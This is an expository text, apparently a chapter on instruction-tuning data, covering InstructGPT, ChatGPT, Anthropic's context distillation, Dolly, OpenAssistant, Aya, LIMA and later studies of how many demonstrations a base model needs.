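The reading tests show what the researchers call an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks. On DROP, SFT alone cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no solved examples. With solved examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, so it could still do the task and had probably only stopped answering in the expected form by default. PPO without pretraining text did more damage and lowered the score even with solved examples.

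### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether research datasets could replace the annotators by fine-tuning the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's and T0's data. For each collection, they used about a million examples and kept the version that the reward model scored highest. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as in the annotators' dataset.

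On customers' prompts, both models trained on the converted benchmarks did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best few-shot prompt, spending an hour each.

The FLAN and T0 models both did worse than the SFT model. The paper calls the difference slight, but it looks larger in the win rates. Annotators preferred the FLAN model's output to the SFT model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's output to FLAN's 78% of the time and to T0's 79% of the time.

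The paper gives two reasons. First, public datasets favour classification and question answering because they are easy to score, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples.

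The comparison favours the annotators' data. Some of the SFT model's training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, and the annotators had written the demonstrations under OpenAI's rules. On tests like SQuAD, where SFT lowered GPT-3's score, FLAN's data might well have produced better results. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark data alone do not prepare a model for customers' requests, but it does not show that such data are useless, and the paper recommends combining the two kinds.

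### Whose judgement the model copied

Most of InstructGPT's knowledge came from GPT-3. Andresen reports that none of the annotators were programmers, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code. It could also follow instructions in French, although over 96% of the data were in English. Ouyang suspected that this came from the variety of uses in the training data. OpenAI argued that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities the base model already has, citing the fact that it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The annotators mainly supplied judgements about what a good answer looks like.

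When two contractors compared the same outputs, they agreed 73% of the time. Researchers on the earlier summarization project had agreed with one another equally often, so the disagreements are not a sign of careless work. The figure covers only choices between existing answers. Two people who write an answer to the same open-ended prompt will almost never produce the same text, and SFT trains the model on whichever version it receives.

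Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators to find out whether the model had merely learned one team's preferences. The new group had not gone through the screening or produced any training data, yet it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This is reassuring, but both groups came from the same two suppliers and may have had similar backgrounds.

What is known about those backgrounds comes from a voluntary survey that 19 contractors, roughly half the team, completed. About three quarters of them were under 35, and 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%, with the rest from seven other countries. Seventeen respondents agreed that their pay was fair. The survey was anonymous, but people who disliked the work may have been less inclined to fill it in. The sample is also small, so each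 respondent accounts for about 5% of the total.

OpenAI's researchers also influenced the model through the rules they wrote and the answers they gave in the chat room. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told annotators to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty) when ranking answers.

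Customers also influenced the result by choosing what to ask. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group included disproportionately many people from the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all this and claim only to have matched the preferences of a particular group for a particular use.

### Training on the model's best answers

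InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI noted that the deployed versions used the same human data as the models in the paper, but a "similar but slightly different" training method.

Later that year, OpenAI disclosed how it had made text-davinci-002, a popular successor. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. Many people had assumed the model was a product of RLHF.

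This method resembles rejection sampling, with people in place of a reward model. A model writes answers, annotators grade them, and the developer keeps only those with top marks as further training examples, using the same loss as for any demonstration. Grading an answer is usually quicker than writing one. If the samples come from the model being trained, they are also on-policy, which avoids some of the mismatch between the annotator's text and the model's own. However, the model can only learn from answers it already produces some of the time.

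In November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with its predecessor. On 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the newer model classified sentiment far better when the prompt had no solved examples. With four solved examples, it did slightly worse, with 87.2% correct against the older model's 91.6%. It was also better at rhyme and metre. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer than the older model's, and when asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, while the older model wrote 23.

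The comparison is informal, and Scale had an interest in the outcome because it supplied the human feedback for the newer model. The two models may also have differed in ways other than the use of PPO. Still, the results fit the paper's finding that reinforcement learning can improve on supervised training, and they suggest that longer answers were part of the change.

### ChatGPT and conversations written by one person

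ChatGPT came out in the same month. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same method as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected data. The main difference in the demonstrations was that annotators, whom OpenAI called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it converted into dialogue form.

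ChatGPT's trainers could see suggestions written by a model while they composed the assistant's replies. Some of the text in these demonstrations may have come from the model, with a person choosing and editing it.

Writing both sides of a conversation lets an annotator show more than a single prompt and answer can, such as a follow-up question that depends on an earlier reply. But the annotator knows what the imaginary user wants, so the user's messages may be clearer than real ones. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. The one-person conversations might be part of the reason, though OpenAI did not say so.

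The post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a user who asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Ouyang and colleagues had blamed mistakes like InstructGPT's on a shortage of training prompts with false premises. OpenAI chose the example itself, and it doesn't show whether the new demonstrations or the reinforcement learning caused the change.

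OpenAI also identified a general problem with demonstrations. They reflect what the writer knows, but the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned. Suppose an annotator writes down the year a small town's bridge opened. If the base model has never encountered that fact, the example can't teach it to recall the year, but can teach it to answer questions about obscure dates with a confident year, which it may make up. Conversely, an annotator who writes "I don't know" can teach a model to give that answer even when it has learned the fact.

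More careful annotators would not solve this, because their answers could be accurate and still mislead the model. Sampling from the model and grading the results helps somewhat, since a grader can mark down a confident wrong guess. But graders have biases too. OpenAI partly attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

### Anthropic's distilled prompt

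In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI argued that a system can learn what humans want only if humans are part of the process. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, agreed but gave people a different role, and its first assistants needed hardly any written demonstrations.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. A base model that reads this prompt before a user's question tends to continue in the same manner. But the prompt is about 4,600 words long, so it takes up much of the text the model can handle at once.

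They removed the need for it with a technique called context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Let $C$ be the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy in training. The loss on a text $X$ is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probability distribution is from the first. It is zero when the copy, without the prompt, gives every continuation the same probability as the original gives it with the prompt.

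In SFT, the target at each position is the one token the annotator wrote, while in context distillation it is the prompted model's probabilities for all possible tokens. If the prompted model would begin its answer with "Paris" 60% of the time and with "The" 30% of the time, the copy learns both openings in those proportions, whereas training on a demonstration that begins with "Paris" would make "The" less likely. Because the targets come from the model itself, they cannot require facts it has never learned, but the copy also inherits the prompted model's mistakes and can do no better than that model.

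*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) started from distilled models. Crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the better one. Their choices trained the reward model. The crowdworkers wrote the user's side of the conversation but did not have to write the assistant's.

InstructGPT's results give some idea of what Anthropic gave up by skipping demonstrations. A good prompt closed most of the gap between GPT-3 and the SFT model, and RLHF then improved the model more than SFT had. A prompted model could therefore be a reasonable starting point if the base model was good enough to follow the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic used different base models, prompts and annotators, so their published results don't show which starting point was better.

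## Demonstrations by employees and volunteers in Dolly, OpenAssistant and Aya

In 2023 and 2024, three projects collected demonstrations without a laboratory's budget and published them for anyone to download. Databricks, a data software company, had its employees write Dolly 15k. OpenAssistant, which grew out of the open-source machine learning community, and Aya, led by the research group Cohere For AI, relied on volunteers. Little such data was public before then. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that human feedback is expensive to create and often stays proprietary.

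Developers outside the big laboratories had two cheaper options. They could convert research datasets, as FLAN and T0 had done, but the resulting examples poorly matched users' requests. They could also have a model such as ChatGPT write the answers, but its provider's terms of service restricted using them to train other models.

### Why licences favoured human writers

Databricks released the first version of its Dolly model in March 2023. It followed Stanford's Alpaca, which had learned ChatGPT-like behaviour from about 50,000 questions and answers, according to Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023). Training Dolly on the Alpaca data cost less than $30, according to the company's *Free Dolly* (2023). Chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that users most often asked whether they could use the model commercially. They could not, because the Stanford team had generated its data with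 OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's terms at the time forbade anyone to train a competing model on its output.

Databricks therefore needed answers it was free to use, not more computing power. The people who write an answer, or their employer, can normally decide who may train on it. In April 2023 Databricks released about 15,000 new pairs written by its employees under CC BY-SA 3.0, a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. According to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*, the company called this the first open-source, human-generated instruction corpus designed to make a model interact like ChatGPT.

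Restrictions on a dataset can also carry over to datasets derived from it. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) compares the licences of ten instruction collections and lists both Alpaca and Bactrian-X as closed to commercial use. Bactrian-X covers 52 languages and includes material machine-translated from Alpaca and Dolly.

Human-written data can be released under an open licence, but the owner has to choose one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released No Robots in 2023 under a licence that rules out commercial use. As with Alpaca, companies therefore couldn't use it to build products. The first thread on the dataset's discussion page, Hugging Face's *no_robots*, is titled "non-commercial license".

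| Collection | Who wrote it | Size | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 15k | Databricks employees | About 15,000 pairs | English | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages | 35 | "Fully permissive" |
| Aya Dataset | Volunteers, from 2,997 registered users | 204,114 pairs | 65 | Apache 2.0 (commercial use allowed) |
| No Robots | Skilled annotators | 10,000 examples | English | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |

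### Getting people to write

Databricks ran a contest in which its 5,000 employees could submit entries and improve those of colleagues. Ghodsi described the process as "gamified" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The tasks came from the InstructGPT paper and included brainstorming, classification, summarization, creative writing, and questions with or without a passage to consult. Databricks (2023) kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and warned users that this may have made the entries less rigorous.

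No Robots also uses InstructGPT's categories, but its examples are spread unevenly across them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 4,560 generation examples out of 10,000, compared with 350 for coding and 190 for extracting information. The card attributes the dataset to "skilled human annotators" but leaves blank the fields for who they were and how they worked.

OpenAssistant could not assign work to its volunteers, so its website split conversations into small tasks. The project kept a volunteer's contribution even if it was a single prompt, reply or rating. Each task earned points towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing an assistant's reply earned more points than writing a prompt, but many of the points for a reply came later, and only if other volunteers ranked it highly.

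Many volunteers said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant, although it often required research. Prompts still accumulated much faster than replies, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset consist of a single unanswered prompt. OpenAssistant was short of replies, whereas OpenAI had started with people willing to write answers but too few real requests.

Aya also had points and a leaderboard, but Singh and colleagues attribute contributors' commitment mainly to community, identity and social justice. The volunteer who coordinated work in Malagasy planned to use the data for voice-to-text apps for people who cannot read. The Telugu coordinator included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as the group could find. Some contributors wrote entries with their grandparents.

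Aya's Burmese effort began well, with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. The organizers tried to send gifts to committed contributors, but gave up on sending them to Palestine because postage would have cost $294 per T-shirt.

### From a first prompt to a ranking

OpenAssistant stores conversations as trees. The first prompt is the root of a tree, and each message can have several alternative replies. Any path down from the root is a complete conversation, which the project calls a thread.

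The example below is invented but follows the published procedure. The settings printed in the paper allow two replies per message and this example has three, but the settings changed during the project.

1. A volunteer submits the prompt "Which planet has the shortest day?" It waits in a lottery until the system selects it.
2. Three other volunteers check it for spam and rule-breaking. If enough of them approve, the tree starts to grow.
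3. Three people write replies as the assistant. Reply A names Jupiter, with a day of about ten hours. Reply B admits to not knowing. Reply C names Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun.
4. Reviewers label each reply, with three reviews per reply. They can also rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale.
5. Three volunteers rank the replies. The guidelines put a correct answer first, an admission of ignorance second and a wrong answer last. Two volunteers rank them A, B, C. The third believes the Mercury answer and ranks them C, A, B.
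6. The software merges the rankings. A beats B three times out of three, A beats C twice, and B beats C twice. It accepts these results in order of strength and skips any that would create a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The final order is A, B, C.
7. Someone replies as the user, perhaps asking why Jupiter spins so fast, and the process repeats. The tree aims for nine messages in total.

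Completed trees contain 8.4 messages on average. A developer can use the best thread as a demonstration, with the user's messages masked, and use the rankings as preference comparisons. Because the tasks are separate, different people can write the two sides of a conversation, whereas ChatGPT's trainers each wrote both.

The rule in step 5 penalizes confident errors, but it rewards honesty about what the writer knows, not about what the model knows.

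### What review caught and what it missed

Employees who edited their colleagues' entries for Dolly missed errors that a simple program could have found. After the release, Databricks removed entries in which the instruction and the response were identical. It also fixed lines with duplicated responses and deleted bracketed reference marks that employees had copied along with text from Wikipedia. Before these fixes, a few entries trained models to repeat the instruction or cite footnotes that did not exist.

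OpenAssistant's reviewers were stricter. Kilcher and colleagues examined 74,781 messages from completed trees in five languages and found that reviewers or moderators had deleted 3,422 (4.6%). An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages higher scores on average than the others, but the scores were still low. Many were probably deleted for other reasons, such as factual errors, bad grammar, or being a reply to a deleted message. Moderators also had a private "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them.

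The hardest thing to check was whether a person had written the text. ChatGPT was free and popular by then, and pasting in its answers was an easy way to earn points. The organizers banned users they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but they acknowledge that some of ChatGPT's text may remain. The search would have missed answers from which a careful volunteer had deleted those phrases. Any remaining ChatGPT text weakens the main legal advantage of a human-written collection.

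Aya's volunteers could write a new pair, edit an existing one or rate someone else's edit. The existing pairs included about a million machine-translated from other datasets, but only 7,757 of these made it into the final dataset after editing. Another 13,872 entries are edited versions of other existing data. Volunteers edited one another's work much more often, producing 43,641 entries. The dataset also includes the volunteers' originals, so about a fifth of its 204,114 pairs are edited versions of other pairs in it.

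A contributor who misunderstood the task could submit many entries before anyone stopped them. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic by using the start of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the answer. These entries only demonstrate how to continue a text, which a base model already does. Singh and colleagues note that adding an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have fixed them.

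### Longer answers

Both volunteer projects encouraged volunteers to write more. In its guidelines, OpenAssistant asked for concise replies and told people not to rank by length, but its website showed a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages. Halfway through the project, Aya introduced a score based on ratings from other volunteers and advised people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers then became much longer. Editing lengthened answers by 25% on average, and by 40% when the original came from another Aya volunteer.

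Singh and colleagues found that longer pairs received higher approval, and they recommend longer prompts and answers partly for that reason. However, the correlation was only 0.27, and the reviewers knew that the project wanted fuller answers, so they may have been rewarding people for following that advice. OpenAI had attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to a similar preference among its trainers.

Answer length also varied greatly by language. In Yoruba, the average answer was about 26 times as long as the prompt, while in Japanese it was about a third shorter than the prompt. A model trained on these pairs could plausibly learn to give long answers in one language and short ones in another, simply because different people wrote the examples.

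### Who did most of the writing

Although OpenAssistant had many contributors, a small number of them wrote a significant share of its messages. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The organizers recruited respondents through the project's Discord server, so the survey probably overrepresents the most active contributors, but they also wrote the most.

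Databricks had a similar imbalance. Its employees worked in 40 countries, but Ghodsi told Tech Brew that they were mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". He argued that this mattered less for the business uses he had in mind.

English makes up 42.8% of OpenAssistant by Singh and colleagues' count. Spanish is second, because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project. Aya set out to avoid this kind of imbalance, and only about 2% of its pairs are in English. Malagasy has the most pairs, with 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, with 79. Singh and colleagues excluded languages with fewer than 50 contributions.

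Aya's most important achievement is probably its inclusion of 31 languages, out of 65, for which little digital text or data exists. But the median language had only 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. A model trained on the Sindhi pairs would learn one volunteer's interests, opinions and level of formality as if they belonged to the language. Even a large group of contributors can have a narrow perspective, and Singh and colleagues warn that the French data may cover France's food and history while neglecting Québec, Togo and Senegal.

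Translation would have given every language the same amount of data, but it can make a prompt unanswerable. One of Dolly's prompts asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". Translation software turned the choice into "discouraged or tired" in Spanish, and neither is a fish. Other prompts translate correctly but make little sense abroad, such as a question about why American football is called football when the players mostly use their hands.

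### What the first models achieved

Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on the employees' entries alone, starting from Pythia-12b, a base model from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Databricks described it as "not a state-of-the-art model" but said it followed instructions surprisingly well compared with its base. Andy Thurai, an industry analyst quoted by Tech Brew, warned that its answers could be rude, short or toxic. The base model had been trained on unfiltered web text, and 15,000 business-oriented examples were unlikely to remove all the effects of that training.

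OpenAssistant published more results. The table's first two columns give average scores on seven standard language tests, before and after training. The chat rating comes from comparisons judged by language models, and the last column shows the share of programming problems solved. The table includes ChatGPT for reference.

| Model | Tests, base model | Tests, after training | Chat rating | Programming |
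|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, SFT | 60.33 | 60.28 | 997 | 10% |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked threads | 72.29 | 74.04 | 1192 | 9% |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on a mix of datasets | 72.29 | 74.40 | 1053 | 13% |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | not given | 68.03 | 979 | 20% |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | not given | 68.51 | 1068 | 15% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | | | 1110 | 72% |

Kilcher and colleagues write that the trained models consistently outperformed their base models, but Pythia did not improve. Falcon, trained only on the best OpenAssistant threads, had a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but solved one eighth as many programming problems. Training on volunteers' conversations could evidently make a base model sound like a good assistant, but it did not supply the programming ability the model lacked.

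The chat rating should be treated with some caution because language models are unreliable judges. Hugging Face warns users of No Robots that benchmarks judged by models such as GPT-4 tend to favour models trained on GPT output, and recommends human ratings as well. If anything, that bias should have helped ChatGPT here.

RLHF helped less than it had at OpenAI, improving LLaMA's chat rating but lowering its programming score. Kilcher and colleagues suspect their reward model was the cause. OpenAI had trained its reward model on rankings of its own model's answers, while OpenAssistant used off-policy rankings of answers written by volunteers, which it already needed for quality control. The reward model was then used to score text from a language model, whose mistakes might be quite different from a volunteer's.

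Aya's hand-written pairs are harder to assess. According to *Aya Model* (2024), the model that Cohere For AI released with the dataset was also trained on much other data, including 18.9 million examples produced from volunteers' templates. That is over 90 times the number of pairs in the Aya Dataset, so the model's overall performance is little evidence of what those pairs contributed.

Other projects soon reused these collections. OpenAssistant's mixed training set for Falcon included 14,250 entries from Dolly, alongside conversations in which a language model had written the replies. Aya's organizers picked 200 Dolly prompts that did not depend on local knowledge and translated them into 101 languages as a test set. Lambert's companion code still used No Robots in 2026. Dolly also remains easy to obtain. *Databricks Dolly 15k*, a page on the Indian government's AI platform, AIKosh, was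 updated in August 2026, though it had recorded only three downloads.

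## LIMA and the case for one thousand examples

Dolly, OpenAssistant and Aya each collected well over 10,000 entries. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples a good base model needs. The team, mostly from Meta, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Two of its members, Efrat and Levy, had earlier found GPT-2 nearly useless at following instructions.

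LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", tested what the team called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining. Alignment, here meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already continue a page as a quiz, a forum argument or a helpful reply, and on this view tuning only trains it to pick the helpful reply. A fairly small set of examples should then be enough.

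### Where the examples came from

People wrote the answers, but most were posting on websites and weren't thinking about training a model. Lengths in the table are in tokens, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Source | Examples | Mean prompt length | Mean answer length | Share of answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
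| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit, fiction written to a prompt | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| LIMA's authors | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer communities, each devoted to one subject. Zhou and colleagues sampled across 174 of them so that the largest, such as programming, would not dominate. They took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They then automatically discarded answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used an article's title as the prompt and its body as the answer, changing openings such as "This article" to "The following answer". Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the team chose the Reddit examples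 by hand.

The team wrote 200 more prompts and answers, keeping a single tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it. One prompt is a request for an email inviting friends to a book club. Thirteen of the training prompts are requests for something harmful or offensive, and their answers are full or partial refusals with an explanation. The 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions cover 50 different writing tasks, and the team lightly edited some of them to match its own style.

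LIMA's thousand examples contain more text than their number suggests. InstructGPT's dataset had about 13 times as many examples, but its answers totaled only about 620,000 tokens, compared with about 685,000 for LIMA's. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently, and LIMA's training cut off texts longer than 2,048 tokens. Still, LIMA is better evidence that a developer can manage with few examples than with little text. The team saved effort mostly by finding good existing answers, and wrote only about a tenth of the answer text itself.

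### How LIMA compared with its rivals

As at OpenAI, the loss on held-out examples rose during training even as the answers improved. The team therefore chose the final version by reading answers to 50 development prompts. It then tested LIMA on 300 other prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from team members who had not written training prompts. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one or said neither was better. The other models' answers date from April 2023, and their developers have since replaced all four models.

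| Rival in April 2023 | LIMA equal or preferred | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003, or text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The middle column combines wins with ties, so the 43% against GPT-4 includes cases where LIMA only tied. The result against DaVinci003 is more striking, because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples.

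Members of the team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers, judging 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. Most of these prompts had a related training example, so the team examined 20 that did not. Four of those answers failed and nine were excellent, which suggests that LIMA had learned more than a set of formats to copy. The test may still have been easier for LIMA than strangers' requests would have been. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote the training and test prompts had been in close contact and shared some assumptions.

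LIMA gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, which is impressive given that only 13 of its training examples were refusals. It did worse on the ten prompts with malicious intent, answering only six safely. It refused to supply a celebrity's address, but it recommended a drug when a user wanted to put something in a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet. The 13 refusals seem to have taught LIMA to recognize openly harmful requests better than disguised ones.

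### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets. They used 2,000 examples for the main comparisons because training was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT then graded each model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher than the one trained on wikiHow. The team attributes this to variety, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something. The two sources also differ in other ways, including answer length, as the team partly concedes. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average score by half a point. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold did not raise it.

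The grading instructions weaken this last result. To earn a 6, an answer had to use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, while an equally insightful but poorly organized answer earned a 5. The filters also selected partly for style. A model could learn the preferred layout from the smallest dataset and then have little room to improve its score, even if it was still getting better at solving problems. The ablation shows only that training on more Stack Exchange answers did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness, not that more demonstrations are useless.

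The dialogue experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA's original training set contained no conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The team then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model with all 30 added to the original set. Excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The team held and graded the conversations itself, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the drop in failures is large. Thirty dialogues probably could not have taught the model to hold a conversation unless it was already close to doing so. Similarly, six examples with special layouts were enough for LIMA to write a marketing plan under the headings a user had specified, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

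### What a preference vote can miss

Crowdworkers often liked LIMA's answers as much as a rival model's, so the team concluded that the model had little left to learn from further training. But they may have favoured clear, friendly answers without checking their accuracy. Even if they did check, equal ratings on everyday requests are weak evidence of equal performance on harder tasks, which hardly appear in the test. Critics of small models trained to imitate ChatGPT raised the same concern.

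In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this directly by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3 8B, a later Meta base model. They trained one copy on LIMA's 1,000 examples and each of the others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining two facts. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers, with the voting instructions from the LIMA paper.

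| Test | Correct, LIMA data | Correct, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model | GPT-4o prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-fact questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o, the judge, overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong about 85% of the time. On the two-fact questions, its votes agreed with the accuracy scores, so voting does not always mislead. The mathematics answers in the task data are terse chains of sub-questions, and GPT-4o may have voted against that style. People might also have voted differently, though in the LIMA study GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers nearly as often as the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

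Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of training examples, using several sizes of Llama and Mistral models. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

With an illustrative value of $b = 10$, doubling the number of examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.07, and a 16-fold increase would multiply it by about 1.32. Each further gain requires many more examples, but the curve does not flatten after the first thousand. The pattern was clearest for mathematics, programming and two-fact questions, and less regular for instruction following, the task closest to what LIMA had tested.

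Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. This explains how LIMA's model could seem fully trained after so few examples. The paper also reports that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but for mathematics both correlations were very high and came from only four versions of the model, so they add little evidence.

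In a further experiment, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended and trained models on a question and answer about each. Direct questions about the events mostly tested memory. The researchers also asked harder questions, such as who is the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. On these, the base model's accuracy rose from 12% to 37%, and that of a copy already trained on two-fact reasoning rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts and make a model better at using them, though invented details about the events remained a major cause of errors.

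The study comes from Scale AI, which would benefit if developers needed more training data. But much of the scoring is objective, and the mathematics trend held on a separate test designed to detect leaked questions. The results are strong evidence against the claim that a small number of examples gives a model the full benefit of tuning.

### What a base model can do without demonstrations

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had found more direct support for the hypothesis by comparing tuned models with their base models one token at a time:

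1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer so far.
3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's next token ranks in the base model's predictions.

The token chosen by the chat version of Llama 2 7B was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the large differences involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Facts needed for the answer, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models differed most near the start of an answer.

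This shows that the base model can continue a good answer once someone has begun it, but the remaining tokens may still matter. At the same rate, a 200-token answer would have about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one of them might determine whether the model refuses. The method also hides compounding errors, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models on their own. Their method, URIAL, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts general instructions and three example answers in the prompt, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B with URIAL also scored higher than its chat version, 4.74 to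 4.67, but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored lower than its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47.

Anthropic had also started from a prompted model, but its prompt was several times longer. URIAL's success suggests that a strong base model can handle many ordinary requests without training on demonstrations. It still needs some in the prompt, and their style matters a great deal. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. The rewritten examples more than doubled the length of its answers and raised every score, including accuracy. Their style may have helped the model recall facts or impressed the judge. URIAL remained weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues accept that these may still require tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues cite later work by Zhao and colleagues in which instruction tuning on better base models outperformed this kind of prompting.

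Other experiments removed most of what the training was supposed to teach. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, replaced full task definitions with ones that described only the permitted outputs, and separately tried examples that paired inputs with wrong answers. Models trained on either did about as well as models trained on the originals. On classification tasks with little training data, instruction tuning got 43% of answers exactly right, while a baseline that guessed at random got 42.6% and an untuned T5 model got 30%. Nearly all the improvement could therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed. This fits the earlier finding that full definitions helped BART most on classification, but it is little evidence about open-ended requests, where nobody can list the permitted answers.

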